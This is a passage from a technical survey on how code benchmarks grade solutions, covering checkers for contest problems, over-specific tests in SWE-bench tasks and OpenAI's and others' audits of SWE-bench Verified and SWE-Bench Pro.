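When only a few checkers are needed, experienced contestants can write them by hand. Deng and colleagues hired contestants to do this for the six Olympiad problems, because the contest publishes its test data and official solutions but not its checkers. They tested each checker on the complete judging system, then rejudged every submission and kept only those whose score did not change. This gives reliable labels, but it would have removed any correct program that a new checker wrongly rejected.

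Researchers have used language models to choose or write checkers for thousands of problems. Wang and colleagues give a model the problem description and ask whether the problem has more than one valid answer. If so, the model writes a checker. Otherwise, it picks one of eight ready-made comparison programs, such as those for whole numbers, decimals or yes/no answers. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) uses a similar prompt, then a second one that asks a model to review and correct the checker.

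It is hard to know whether a checker written by a model works. Wang and colleagues test each new checker on the sample from the problem description, using the sample answer as both the program's output and the judges' answer. If the checker rejects it, the model has to try again. This catches crude errors, but a checker that only compared the two texts would pass, since they are identical. It would then reject all the other valid answers it was meant to accept. Wang and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors occurred on problems with several answers, and that the checkers rejected correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones.

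*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test to choose a checker. A model writes 40 cases, each with an input, a plausible output that may be wrong, the reference solution's output and the expected verdict. It also writes three candidate checkers, and the system keeps the one that gets the most cases right. Since the model writes both the cases and the checkers, it could misread the problem description the same way both times.

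For interactive tasks, the model makes small changes to the reference solution to produce faulty versions, called mutants. It then writes three interactors, and the system picks the one that accepts the reference solution and rejects the most mutants. This process tests for false acceptances much more thoroughly than for false rejections, because it uses many wrong programs but only one correct one. The system could therefore pick an interactor that works only with the reference solution's strategy. Adding a few correct programs with different strategies would expose this problem.

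Zhou and colleagues compared their test suites with four others on 7,538 problems, using 26 human submissions per problem, half of them correct. TACO and HardTests are also collections of contest problems.

| Test suite | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 31.6% | 8.6% |
| TACO | 26.9% | 11.5% |
| HardTests | 25.8% | 12.1% |
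| AutoCode | 14.1% | 3.7% |

These rates measure the entire grader, including its inputs, not just the checkers. CodeContests+ has a checker for every problem, yet it rejected a larger share of correct programs than TACO, which has no custom checkers. Zhou and colleagues say that invalid inputs often cause false rejections, and a checker can't fix those inputs.

On a separate set of 720 recent Codeforces problems, including interactive ones, AutoCode agreed with the official verdict 98.7% of the time. It rejected 1.2% of correct programs and accepted 1.3% of wrong ones. The 14.1% and 1.2% rates aren't directly comparable, because this experiment used a newer model to build the tests, and the submissions came from language models instead of people.

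Errors were also more common on some problems than the average suggests. Each problem had 33 submissions, and at least one verdict was wrong on 14.4% of problems, with more than three wrong on 2.9%. If a quarter of the correct programs were for problems that need a checker, and all the false rejections fell on those, the false rejection rate on those problems would be nearly 5%. When the researchers skipped the step of choosing the best of three candidate checkers, false rejections rose from 1.2% to 1.4%. The margin of error was 0.3 points, so it isn't clear that this step made any difference.

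Researchers also differ on whether a checker should see the judges' answer. *Solvita* (2026) forbids it and prompts the model to verify the output from the input alone, if necessary by working out the answer with a slow but simple method. This keeps mistakes in the reference solution out of the checker, but for an optimisation problem the checker must then find the best value itself, which may be impossible on large inputs. Zlobober's design is more practical there because it compares the output with the judges' value and raises an alarm if that value turns out to be too low.

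### The cost of leaving problems out

Many datasets avoid this work by excluding the problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed problems with several solutions and interactive problems from its training data to reduce false rejections. After this and several other filters, 8,520 problems remained. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reused the same data for the next model, so the same kinds of problems were missing. *PaCoRe* (2026) either has a language model write the checker or skips the problem.

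Some evaluations also leave out these problems. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes every problem that needs a special checker, because having several correct outputs can make its assessments inconsistent. ICPC-Eval and CodeContests+ keep such problems but drop interactive ones. *CodeElo* supports both kinds and argues that earlier benchmarks, which couldn't, failed to measure the full range of a model's ability.

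An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a benchmark has 750 problems with one answer and 250 with several. A model solves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and when it solves a problem with several answers, its output matches the stored one a fifth of the time:

| Policy | Solved according to the grader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct checkers | 450 + 100 of 1,000 | 55% |
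| Exact comparison | 450 + 20 of 1,000 | 47% |
| Exclude problems with several answers | 450 of 750 | 60% |

Excluding problems with many valid answers removes the false rejections, but the score then overstates how well the model does on contest problems in general. The 60% doesn't show that the model is weaker at constructions. If training excludes these problems too, the model gets no practice at choosing among valid answers, and a benchmark with the same exclusion won't reveal the weakness.

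Separate benchmarks can cover some of the problems that general datasets drop. *InteractBench* (2026) consists only of interactive problems with several rounds of questions and a clearly defined protocol, taken from Codeforces, the Japanese contest site AtCoder, the ICPC and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Builders of a general dataset who can't write all the checkers can still record how many problems of each kind they dropped, and keep the descriptions and submissions for those problems so that someone can add the checkers later.

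## Tests tied to one implementation

A repository task can have many correct fixes, just as the job problem had many correct orders, but nobody can write a checker that accepts every patch that resolves an issue. The grader runs the developer's tests instead. Some of these tests are over-specific, so they reject the same correct patches on every run.

Developers usually write tests alongside a fix, to confirm that it works and to warn colleagues if a later change breaks it. Such a test can call a new function by name because the same pull request adds the function. Reviewers may also debate wording or design, and the tests then check for whatever they agreed on. This is harmless inside the project, where anyone who renames the function can also update the test. But a benchmark's solver can't read the discussion or edit the test.

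Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, define over-specific tests with a thought experiment. In it, several competent developers know the repository and have read the task description, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. Each writes a correct fix. The tests are over-specific if any reasonable fix would fail them. Contrived fixes don't count, and neither does a patch that handles only the literal example in the issue.

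### Common forms

Four of the examples below come from tasks for Django. The others are invented.

| What the test checks | Example | A correct fix that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A name the solver has to invent | a new option must be called `edit_only` | the same option under another name |
| Exact message text | the error must read "Unsupported format: xls" | an error that reads "Cannot export to xls" |
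| One value among several | a date field must return "0-0-0" for an impossibly large year | returning what the user typed |
| Internal state | a form field must store its maximum length as the number 255 | storing the text "255", which produces the same web page |
| Calls to another function | `send_email` must run exactly twice | one email addressed to both people |
| A snapshot of the full output | the page must match a saved copy | a page with one extra space |
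| Behaviour from another issue | adding two delayed integers must work, though the issue concerns text | a fix that handles text only |

Tests that count calls usually rely on a mock, a stand-in that replaces a real function and records how the program uses it:

```
with mock.patch("shop.send_email") as send:
    notify(["ana@example.org", "ben@example.org"])
assert send.call_count == 2
```

A better test would use a fake mailbox and check that both people received a message. A snapshot test has a similar weakness, since it compares everything the program printed when only one part matters. Programmers sometimes call these change-detector tests, because they fail whenever the code changes, even if it still works.

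A model can pass an over-specific test by remembering the original fix. While solving the `edit_only` task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. OpenAI treats this as a sign that the model had seen the project's release notes in training. An equally skilled solver without that memory would probably have failed.

### An exact deprecation message

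In the machine-learning library scikit-learn, `TfidfVectorizer` turns texts into tables of word weights. A user noticed that its `transform` method accepts an option called `copy` but ignores it and always passes `copy=False` to the next step. The issue became the SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520. The user ended the issue by asking "Is there anything I am missing?" and didn't say what should happen instead.

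The project's developers decided to deprecate the option, which means warning users that a later version will remove it. Their test looks roughly like this, with the second half of the message left out:

```
msg = "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22. ..."
with pytest.warns(DeprecationWarning, match=msg):
    vectorizer.transform(docs, copy=True)
```

According to OpenAI, the developers arrived at this wording in the pull request's discussion, which the solver can't see. At least two reasonable fixes fail:

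```
# Fix A: make the option work
return self._tfidf.transform(X, copy=copy)        # was copy=False

# Fix B: deprecate it in other words
warnings.warn("copy has no effect and will be removed", DeprecationWarning)
```

A small change to the test lets fix B pass:

```
with pytest.warns(DeprecationWarning, match="copy"):
    vectorizer.transform(docs, copy=True)
```

Fix A is harder to accommodate, because no test can require a warning and also accept a program that never gives one. The description has to include the requirement, for instance "Deprecate the `copy` option and warn anyone who uses it". Fix A then doesn't meet the description, and the test correctly rejects it. A builder who wants to keep the issue exactly as the user wrote it should drop the task.

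### An unstated function name

The task pylint-4551, mentioned earlier for its missing function name, concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. The issue gives an example class whose constructor takes `a: str = None`, where `str` is a type hint indicating that `a` should be text. Pyreverse ignores the hint, and the user wants the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

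A solver might write a small helper, under whatever name seems natural:

```
def type_label(attribute):
    if attribute has a type hint:    return the hint
    otherwise:                       return the type pyreverse worked out
```

The diagram is now correct, but the import of `get_annotation` still fails, so every test in the file fails, including any unrelated to type hints.

The repair is to test the diagram instead of the helper. The test file in Pylint already imports `DotWriter` and other classes that pyreverse uses to build and write diagrams, so a test can go through those:

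```
source = """
class C:
    def __init__(self, a: str = None, b: int = None):
        self.a = a
        self.b = b
"""
labels = draw(source)                     # runs pyreverse, returns each attribute's label
assert "str" in labels["a"].lower()       # accepts str, String and Optional[str]
assert "int" in labels["b"].lower()
```

`draw` is a short function in the test file. The comparison is loose because the user asked only for "something like" the example. The second attribute catches a program that writes `str` next to everything.

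### Tests for three issues, a description of one

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for a number whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a*, then 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. The issue gives the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, and a complete fix needs only a few lines:

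```
if isprime(p) and a % p == 0:
    return [0] if all_roots else 0
```

The developer's pull request fixed this issue and two others, and it also made the function work when *p* is not a prime number. The task, sympy-18199, kept the tests for all three issues but the description of only one. In miniature, with invented numbers for the second line, the tests amount to this:

```
assert nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17, True) == [0]     # the issue in the description
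assert nthroot_mod(8, 3, 15, True) == [2]         # 15 is not prime: a different issue
```

OpenAI found that models often implemented the described fix correctly but failed on the other two issues. Its 2026 audit calls tests that check extra functionality "wide" and tests that accept only one implementation, like pylint's, "narrow".

Deleting the second line fixes the test. The builder could instead add the other two issues to the description, but that would make the task much larger.

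### Deciding whether a detail is fair

The same few questions settle most cases. The procedure below combines the instructions that Aggarwal and Hu gave to language models with the usual options for repair:

1. List everything the tests require of a fix: the names they import, the values and messages they compare, the functions they replace with mocks, and the inputs they use.
2. Look for each item in the task description. If the description states it, the test is fair.
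3. Look for a precedent in nearby code. If a competent developer would find one that leaves only one reasonable choice, the test is fair too, and it helps to write down where the precedent is.
4. For anything left over, describe a reasonable correct fix that would fail. If nobody can think of one, leave the test alone.
5. Otherwise publish the detail in the description, test the same thing through public behaviour, or delete the assertion.

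Publishing a name makes sense when other code will use it, as with a new option in a public function. Internal helpers, stored values and call counts are better tested through public behaviour. Checks that belong to another issue or repeat other assertions are better deleted. If a whole test is deleted, its name should also be removed from the list of required tests, because the grader counts a missing test as failed. Aggarwal and Hu instead keep the name and empty the test's body.

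Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, can apply the first four steps fairly well. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models classified it as over-specific. On held-out tasks, this rule flagged 100 of the 112 that human audits had found over-specific. It also flagged four of the 94 that annotators had cleared and nearly all leading AI agents could solve. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 17 of those 94. All of these tasks were fairly clear cases, so the accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

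The models saw only the description and the tests, so they had to guess at precedents in the code. For its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents the whole repository, because nearby code often resolves apparent ambiguities in the description. Giving models the whole repository seems better for step 3, though it takes more computing time.

### Publishing the interface

To disclose the details that tests depend on, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had people add a list of requirements to every issue in *SWE-Bench Pro*. Where a fix creates or changes public functions or classes, they also added an interface with the names, arguments and file locations that the tests use. One task is to make the website Open Library fetch book data from Google Books. The requirements specify the new function's name, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file it belongs in. If a test checks for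 an exact log message, the requirements are supposed to include that message. A similar entry for `get_annotation` would have prevented the import error in the pylint task.

When the researchers removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. That must explain part of it, but a solver without the requirements also has less information about what to build, so some of the extra failures were probably caused by incorrect code.

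The additions did not remove the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and found 141 whose main defect was a test that required something the description never mentioned. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35% of the same tasks, though nobody has measured how often they wrongly flag tasks from this benchmark. A list of function names doesn't specify which value a function returns in an unusual case, or in what order it lists its results. The tasks are also large, and their reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, so a description can miss many details.

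One of these tasks comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. It has to list the applications installed on a Mac, including one at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name it can't read. Some AI agents used the folder name instead, as the instructions said, and reported `Sample.app`. The test accepts only `Sample`, because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending. Dan and colleagues added this requirement to the instructions, and all five systems they then tried solved the task, which no earlier configuration had done. Eighteen of the tasks with repaired instructions had never been solved by any earlier configuration, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them.

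Published details can also be wrong or reveal too much. In a task from Proton's web applications, the interface given to the solver specifies one type of argument, but the test passes another. In a task for the email program Tutanota, the instructions named the block of code to change. Dan and colleagues therefore state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution achieves it. They discard a task if a test checks how the reference happens to be written.

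They also never loosen a test to fit its description, because they say this changes what the benchmark measures. But adding a hint to the description changes that too, and, as with Terminal-Bench, it requires rerunning every agent instead of regrading saved patches. Neither policy suits every case. Publishing the name `get_annotation` would reveal very little, but publishing sympy's two extra issues would turn one task into three.

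Dan and colleagues check each new description by having an engineer write a fix from the text alone, without having seen the original task or the reference solution. They keep the description only if that fix passes the hidden tests. This gives each task a single positive control that is independent of the reference solution.

*SWE-Nexus* (2026) puts the interface in the code itself. It removes function bodies from a repository but keeps the functions' names and arguments, so the solver can't choose the wrong name. The drawback is that the solver no longer has to decide how to divide the work into functions, which is a large part of designing software.

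### Are conventions part of the job?

One reasonable objection is that professional programmers follow a project's conventions without being told. If every neighbouring function raises a `ValueError` on bad input, a new function should too, even though few bug reports would mention it. A benchmark that spelled out all such details, or stopped testing them, would no longer measure whether a model can work in somebody else's code.

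Some evidence suggests that capable solvers pick up these habits. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged four tasks that annotators had cleared, and these include tests that require a particular order or an exact error message. Nearly all the leading agents pass them anyway, so these tests may reject few correct patches in practice. However, the agents may also pass because they remember the original fix.

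But a test can fairly require a convention only if the solver can find it, and several over-specific tests penalise solvers who follow one. In the Django task with the impossibly large year, the date field already returned what the user had typed for other invalid dates. A solver who followed that precedent would fail, because the test requires "0-0-0". The test that rejects a number stored as text is similar, since Django's own text field stores its maximum length as text. When Aggarwal and Hu changed that test to check the web page instead, 22 of 23 previously rejected patches passed.

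The objection is therefore a good reason to look carefully for precedents in step 3, but a test is still unjustified if its author can't point to one. When people disagree, a few engineers can write fixes without seeing the tests. If they all make the choice the test requires, that choice probably counts as a convention.

### Looser tests also accept more wrong fixes

Aggarwal and Hu measured what happens when a model loosens the tests. They took 108 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that both models had flagged, along with 2,186 patches from 30 leading submissions that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests, with the reference solution in view but none of the failed patches. The researchers accepted a rewrite only if it met three conditions:

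- The old code still failed at least one fail-to-pass test.
- The reference solution passed every test.
- Patches that had passed the original tests still passed.

With the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches passed, or 61%. Some of those patches must be wrong, because weaker tests also accept more incorrect patches. To measure this effect, the researchers took 79 tasks that neither model had flagged and told Claude to loosen one requirement anyway. On these tasks, 120 of 417 failed patches then passed, or 29%. Most of the 120 came from five tasks, and the researchers read a few patches from each. In four of the five tasks, the patches they read fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the original test had covered.

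So the 61% is an upper limit on the share of these patches that the original tests had wrongly rejected. It can't be corrected by simply subtracting 29%, because the two groups of tasks differ. The comparison still suggests that many of the rejected patches were correct, especially as Claude declined to change any of the 79 unflagged tasks when it had the choice. (That last result is weaker than it looks, since Claude was also one of the two models that had cleared those tasks.)

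The three conditions also can't show that a new test is too loose. In another pylint task, pylint-4661, the program has to stop storing its data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that uses `~/.local/share/`. The original test required a different folder, meant for temporary files, and all 30 submissions failed it. All 30 passed the rewritten test, which accepts almost any full path that includes the name pylint. It would accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

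A tighter rewrite would accept only two folders, the one the issue names and the one the reference solution uses. Listing the valid choices is generally safer than removing the check. The builder should then run some known-wrong patches through the new test, preferably ones that fix only the reported example.

### Repair tests written by a language model

Models can also write new tests from scratch, which may create false rejections that weren't there before. Gupta and Joshi's figure of 61.9% for defective repair tests comes from a single study, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. Rajan was trying to reduce false acceptances. For 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks from Astropy and Django, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote extra tests that were meant to fail a wrong patch that the existing tests had accepted. Rajan then ran each new test on the reference solution:

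| Result on the reference solution | New tests |
|---|---|
| Passed | 40 |
| Failed | 65 |
| Crashed or did not run | 6 |

The 61.9% is 65 of the 105 tests that either passed or failed. Rajan examined six defective tests from a related run, and each had an ordinary bug, such as a wrong import path, an argument given twice, or an assertion that reversed what the function's documentation says. These differ from the over-specific tests that developers write, because a test that passes the same argument twice will reject every program, including the merged fix that a developer's test is based on and would accept.

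Gupta and Joshi conclude from this study that tests written by a model mostly reject correct code, but 11 tasks, two projects and one model that is now old are weak evidence for such a general claim. The 105 tests also aren't independent, because the model tried again after each failure, so harder tasks contributed more tests. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 produced acceptable rewrites for 92 of 108 tasks at the first attempt and declined to change another 15. Its task was easier, since it was editing tests that already worked.

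The survey also repeats an early claim that Rajan's method repaired 9 of 11 tasks. That count relied on a language model's predictions of whether each new test would reject the wrong patch. Rajan later ran the tests and withdrew the claim. Three of the 11 tasks had never accepted a wrong patch, and no version of the method repaired more than two of the other eight.

Running each new test on the reference solution takes little effort and would have caught all 65 defective tests. It is just as necessary to run the test on the wrong patch it is meant to reject. Among the tests that had been through the first check and that the model judged effective, 42 gave a conclusive result when run, and the wrong patch also passed 16 of those. Even a test that accepts the reference solution and rejects the wrong patch still needs to be run on a correct patch written by someone else.

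## Human review of tests: SWE-bench Verified and the audits that followed

Much of what researchers know about over-specific tests comes from people reading them one by one. The best-known effort produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, chosen after software developers had read 1,699 tasks and rejected the doubtful ones. In February 2026, OpenAI reviewed the tasks that one of its models kept failing, found most of them defective and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July after auditing SWE-Bench Pro. The percentages from these reviews are easy to misread because each team chose its tasks differently and counted different things as defects.

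### The 2024 procedure

OpenAI worked with 93 developers experienced in Python and drew the 1,699 tasks at random from SWE-bench. It also published the form they filled in, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, so others can repeat most of the procedure:

1. Staff labelled 50 tasks themselves, with great care, and used them as an entrance test. Candidates had to pass it and received detailed feedback.
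2. Three developers reviewed each task separately, which makes about 5,100 reviews, or 55 per developer. They didn't have to know the project beforehand but had time to get familiar with it.
3. Each developer read the issue without following its links or reading the discussion below it, since a solver would see neither, and rated how well it specified the task.
4. The developer then studied the reference solution and its tests, and rated whether all reasonable solutions would pass.
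5. Both ratings needed a written explanation of at least 100 characters. The developer also estimated how long the fix would take, noted any other major problem and gave a confidence score from 1 to 5.
6. OpenAI kept the worst of the three labels for each question. It removed a task if either label was 2 or 3, or if anyone had noted another major problem.

In shortened form, the labels were:

| Label | Issue description | Tests |
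|---|---|---|
| 0 | clear about what a solution needs | accept every possible solution |
| 1 | has gaps, but one sensible reading | may miss some unusual solutions |
| 2 | vague, so it's unclear what would count as success | may miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | almost impossible to understand without more information | too narrow, too broad, or about something else |

The scikit-learn task with the exact deprecation message was the form's example of a 2 for the description and a 3 for the tests.

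The form warned developers to look out for function names, variable names and error messages that appear only in the reference solution. But it also told them to open the original pull request before they read the issue, and a name like `get_annotation` may seem obvious to someone who has just seen it. No question required running code, so developers had to imagine a different correct fix and work out whether it would fail the tests. It would probably be better for reviewers to read the issue first, sketch their own fix and only then look at the tests.

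At least one of the three developers reviewing each task flagged the description in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. Together with other problems, these flags removed 68.3% of the sample. Both flags must have applied to at least 31% of tasks, which makes sense because a detail missing from the description is often what makes a test over-specific. From the remaining 540 or so tasks, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

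### What the 61.1% measures

The 61.1% is the share of tasks whose tests worried at least one of three people. Suppose each developer wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks and correctly flags 60% of faulty ones, independently of the others. The choice of rule then matters a great deal:

| Remove a task if | Sound tasks removed | Faulty tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of three flags it | 27.1% | 93.6% |
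| at least two flag it | 2.8% | 64.8% |
| all three flag it | 0.1% | 21.6% |

The first figure is 1 − 0.9³. With these invented error rates, a flag rate of 61.1% would mean that about 51% of the tasks had faulty tests. If each developer wrongly flagged 20% of sound tasks instead of 10%, the same flag rate would mean that only about 27% did. Nobody knows the real error rates, so the 61.1% doesn't give a reliable count of faulty tasks.

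It also counts tasks rather than correct programs, so it isn't a false-rejection rate. A test labelled 2 may reject only one in ten reasonable solutions.

OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably overzealous. This hardly matters for choosing 500 tasks, since there were plenty of sound ones to spare. But an estimate of how common the problem is should also include the number of tasks that two or three reviewers flagged. Aggarwal and Hu used the public annotations to find tasks on which all three reviewers thought the tests were likely to reject valid solutions, but considered the description clear and saw no other major problem. These made up 6.6% of the 1,699 tasks, about a ninth of the headline figure, though the selection is very strict because it leaves out every task with an unclear description.

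Under the first set of invented rates, one task in twelve would still have faulty tests even though no reviewer had flagged them. The real share could easily be higher, because a requirement that is hard to spot is hard for all three reviewers, so their mistakes aren't independent.

### GPT-4o's score doubles

OpenAI tested its model GPT-4o with several open-source scaffolds, programs that let a model search and edit a code repository. The best result rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified because the tasks had changed.

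GPT-4o solved 33% of the tasks that were kept. Its scores before and after the removal imply that it solved roughly 8% of the removed tasks, so many of those were solvable. If it had solved none of them, its score would have tripled to about 50%, because under a third of the sample was kept.

Some of that difference could arise because the remaining tasks were easier. Developers expected 77.8% of the fixes in the original benchmark to take less than an hour, compared with over 90% in SWE-bench Verified. A shift like this can raise a score on its own. For example, a model that solves 30% of short tasks and 5% of long ones scores 17.5% when half the tasks are short, but 27.5% when 90% are.

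To check whether scores had risen only because the mix of tasks was easier, OpenAI compared scores among tasks with similar estimated times. Scores rose within these groups too. A change in the mix alone would have left them the same, as seems to have happened with SWE-bench Lite, the easier subset. The comparison was fairer because OpenAI's form had told developers to estimate the time as if any ambiguity in the issue had already been cleared up, so a vague but simple task counted as short.

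The check supports OpenAI's explanation, but the groups are broad, so the tasks kept within each one may still be easier than those removed. Only 45 of the 500 tasks were estimated to take over an hour, and OpenAI ran each scaffold just once. The increase was clearest in the two groups with the shortest time estimates, which contain nearly all the tasks.

### The February 2026 audit

The first estimates of how many flawed tasks the filter had missed were reassuring. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) looked at 85 tasks that none of the five best systems had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 invalid. They applied that rate to the other unsolved tasks, and then to those that only one or two systems had solved, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They tried to be strict, counting one task as invalid because the issue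 mentioned a problem with negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes.

OpenAI then reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers read each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The second check was important because, at the 10% error rate used above, 47% of sound tasks would be wrongly flagged by at least one of six reviewers.

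| Defect | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one implementation | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check functions the description omits | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| **Total** | **59.4%** | **82** | **16.4%** |

The 59.4% figure, which news of the audit often led with, describes only tasks selected because a strong model failed them. A test that rejects correct code makes failure more likely, so such a sample will contain a higher share of bad tests than the whole benchmark. The audit shows that at least 16.4% of all 500 tasks were defective. The true share may be higher, because the audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have over-specific tests that o3 happened to satisfy.

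Aggarwal and Hu's two language models covered all 500 tasks and flagged 23% as over-specific. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. Tests that reject correct patches would produce such a gap, but the models might also have been picking up some other feature of hard tasks. Counting every patch that passed the loosened tests as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of those submissions' totals, or up to 12 percentage points, though some of those patches are wrong.

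Brand and Denain had found 35% of their unsolved tasks invalid, much less than 59.4%. They had only 40 tasks, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%. That range is still below 59.4%, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two groups chose their tasks differently, and they may also have disagreed about what a competent developer could infer.

Three developers reviewed each of the 82 defective tasks in 2024, and none gave it a severe label, though one such label would have removed the task. The later reviewers had more time per task and started from a list of suspicious ones. A benchmark builder with a limited budget could likewise review every task lightly, then thoroughly review those that strong models keep failing.

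### Passing from memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. One was the Django task with the unstated `edit_only` option, a name the model recalled from a later version of Django.

To find out whether other models had been exposed to the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the reference solution and could vary its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the details itself. Each of the three models reproduced the fix for at least one task. GPT-5.2-Chat named the right method and wrote the exact new condition after being shown one sentence from the issue. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini was given only a task's ID and returned details of both the description and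 the fix.

These are OpenAI's strongest examples, so they don't show how often a model passes a test because it remembers the fix. Still, the 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, and the best published score had risen by 6 points over the previous six months. A model could have gained about that much by remembering more fixes, without being any better at programming.

Over-specific tests and memorisation therefore partly mask each other's effects on scores. The tests lower the scores of models that solve the task independently, while memorisation helps other models pass the same tests. Using code the models haven't memorised, such as private code, would expose more false rejections.

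Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of unstated names on a different benchmark, SWE-Milestone. In 25 of its 98 graded milestones, a test depended on a name or file path the solver could not infer. The parts of the software with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. When Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of models largely unchanged, but those tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original names.

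Ding also compared four other benchmarks. In those whose task descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, at least a third of the tasks had the problem. Almost no tasks had it in the benchmarks where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. This is some evidence that screening works, although three reviewers missed an unstated name in the pylint task.

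### Asking maintainers instead

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest whether they would merge 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch. To measure their inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

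The main study left out patches that had failed the tests. METR counted them all as ones the maintainers would have refused, and so assumed that the tests never reject a patch worth merging. Its reasons were that developers had already screened the tasks for unfair tests, and that when maintainers looked at 31 failed patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch wrongly rejected on only one issue (3.7%).

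OpenAI had published its February audit two weeks earlier, which weakens the first reason. The second rests on very few cases. Even if the 27 issues were a random sample, one rejection would be compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, and METR notes that the patches were not chosen at random but came from a pilot and a later check. The maintainers' standard also makes the figure look low. They turned down a third of already merged human patches, so they probably also turned down some correct AI patches that failed only because of a bad test. The 3.7% also isn't comparable to the false-rejection rate, because it is a share of failures and the false-rejection rate is a share of correct programs.

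METR's main conclusion doesn't depend much on its assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The five models it studied passed the tests on a little over half the tasks, so if maintainers would have merged 16% of the failed patches, the models' overall acceptance rate would rise by about seven percentage points. The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 points before any adjustment for inconsistency. But the assumption would be a poor one to copy in a study of strict tests, because it sets the rate at which tests reject acceptable patches to zero in advance.

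### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro added requirements and interfaces to avoid these problems. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), its creators acknowledged in their original paper that test suites can still reject valid alternatives.

OpenAI published its audit of the 731 public tasks on July 8, 2026, a date confirmed by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed:

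- **Agents:** AI agents examined each task with access to its code. They could run the tests and investigate failed attempts, and they repeated the work several times. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- **Engineers:** five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They had to form their own opinion from the description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

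OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and retracted its recommendation. In a reported 74% of cases, the engineers' judgment of the type of defect matched a category the agents had chosen. The two reviews didn't necessarily disagree about whether the remaining quarter of the tasks were broken.

"Broken" included both tasks that were too easy to pass and tasks that rejected correct work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the second kind from the Open Library project, where the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. Weak tests were the defect the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Without those tasks, the totals are 24.7% and 23.3%. The two reviews therefore found similar numbers of tasks with strict tests or faulty descriptions, and differed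 mainly on how many had tests that were too weak.

An independent reviewer of the full set estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. The upper end of that range is close to OpenAI's figures once the weak tests are left out, though the range looks much lower than 30%.

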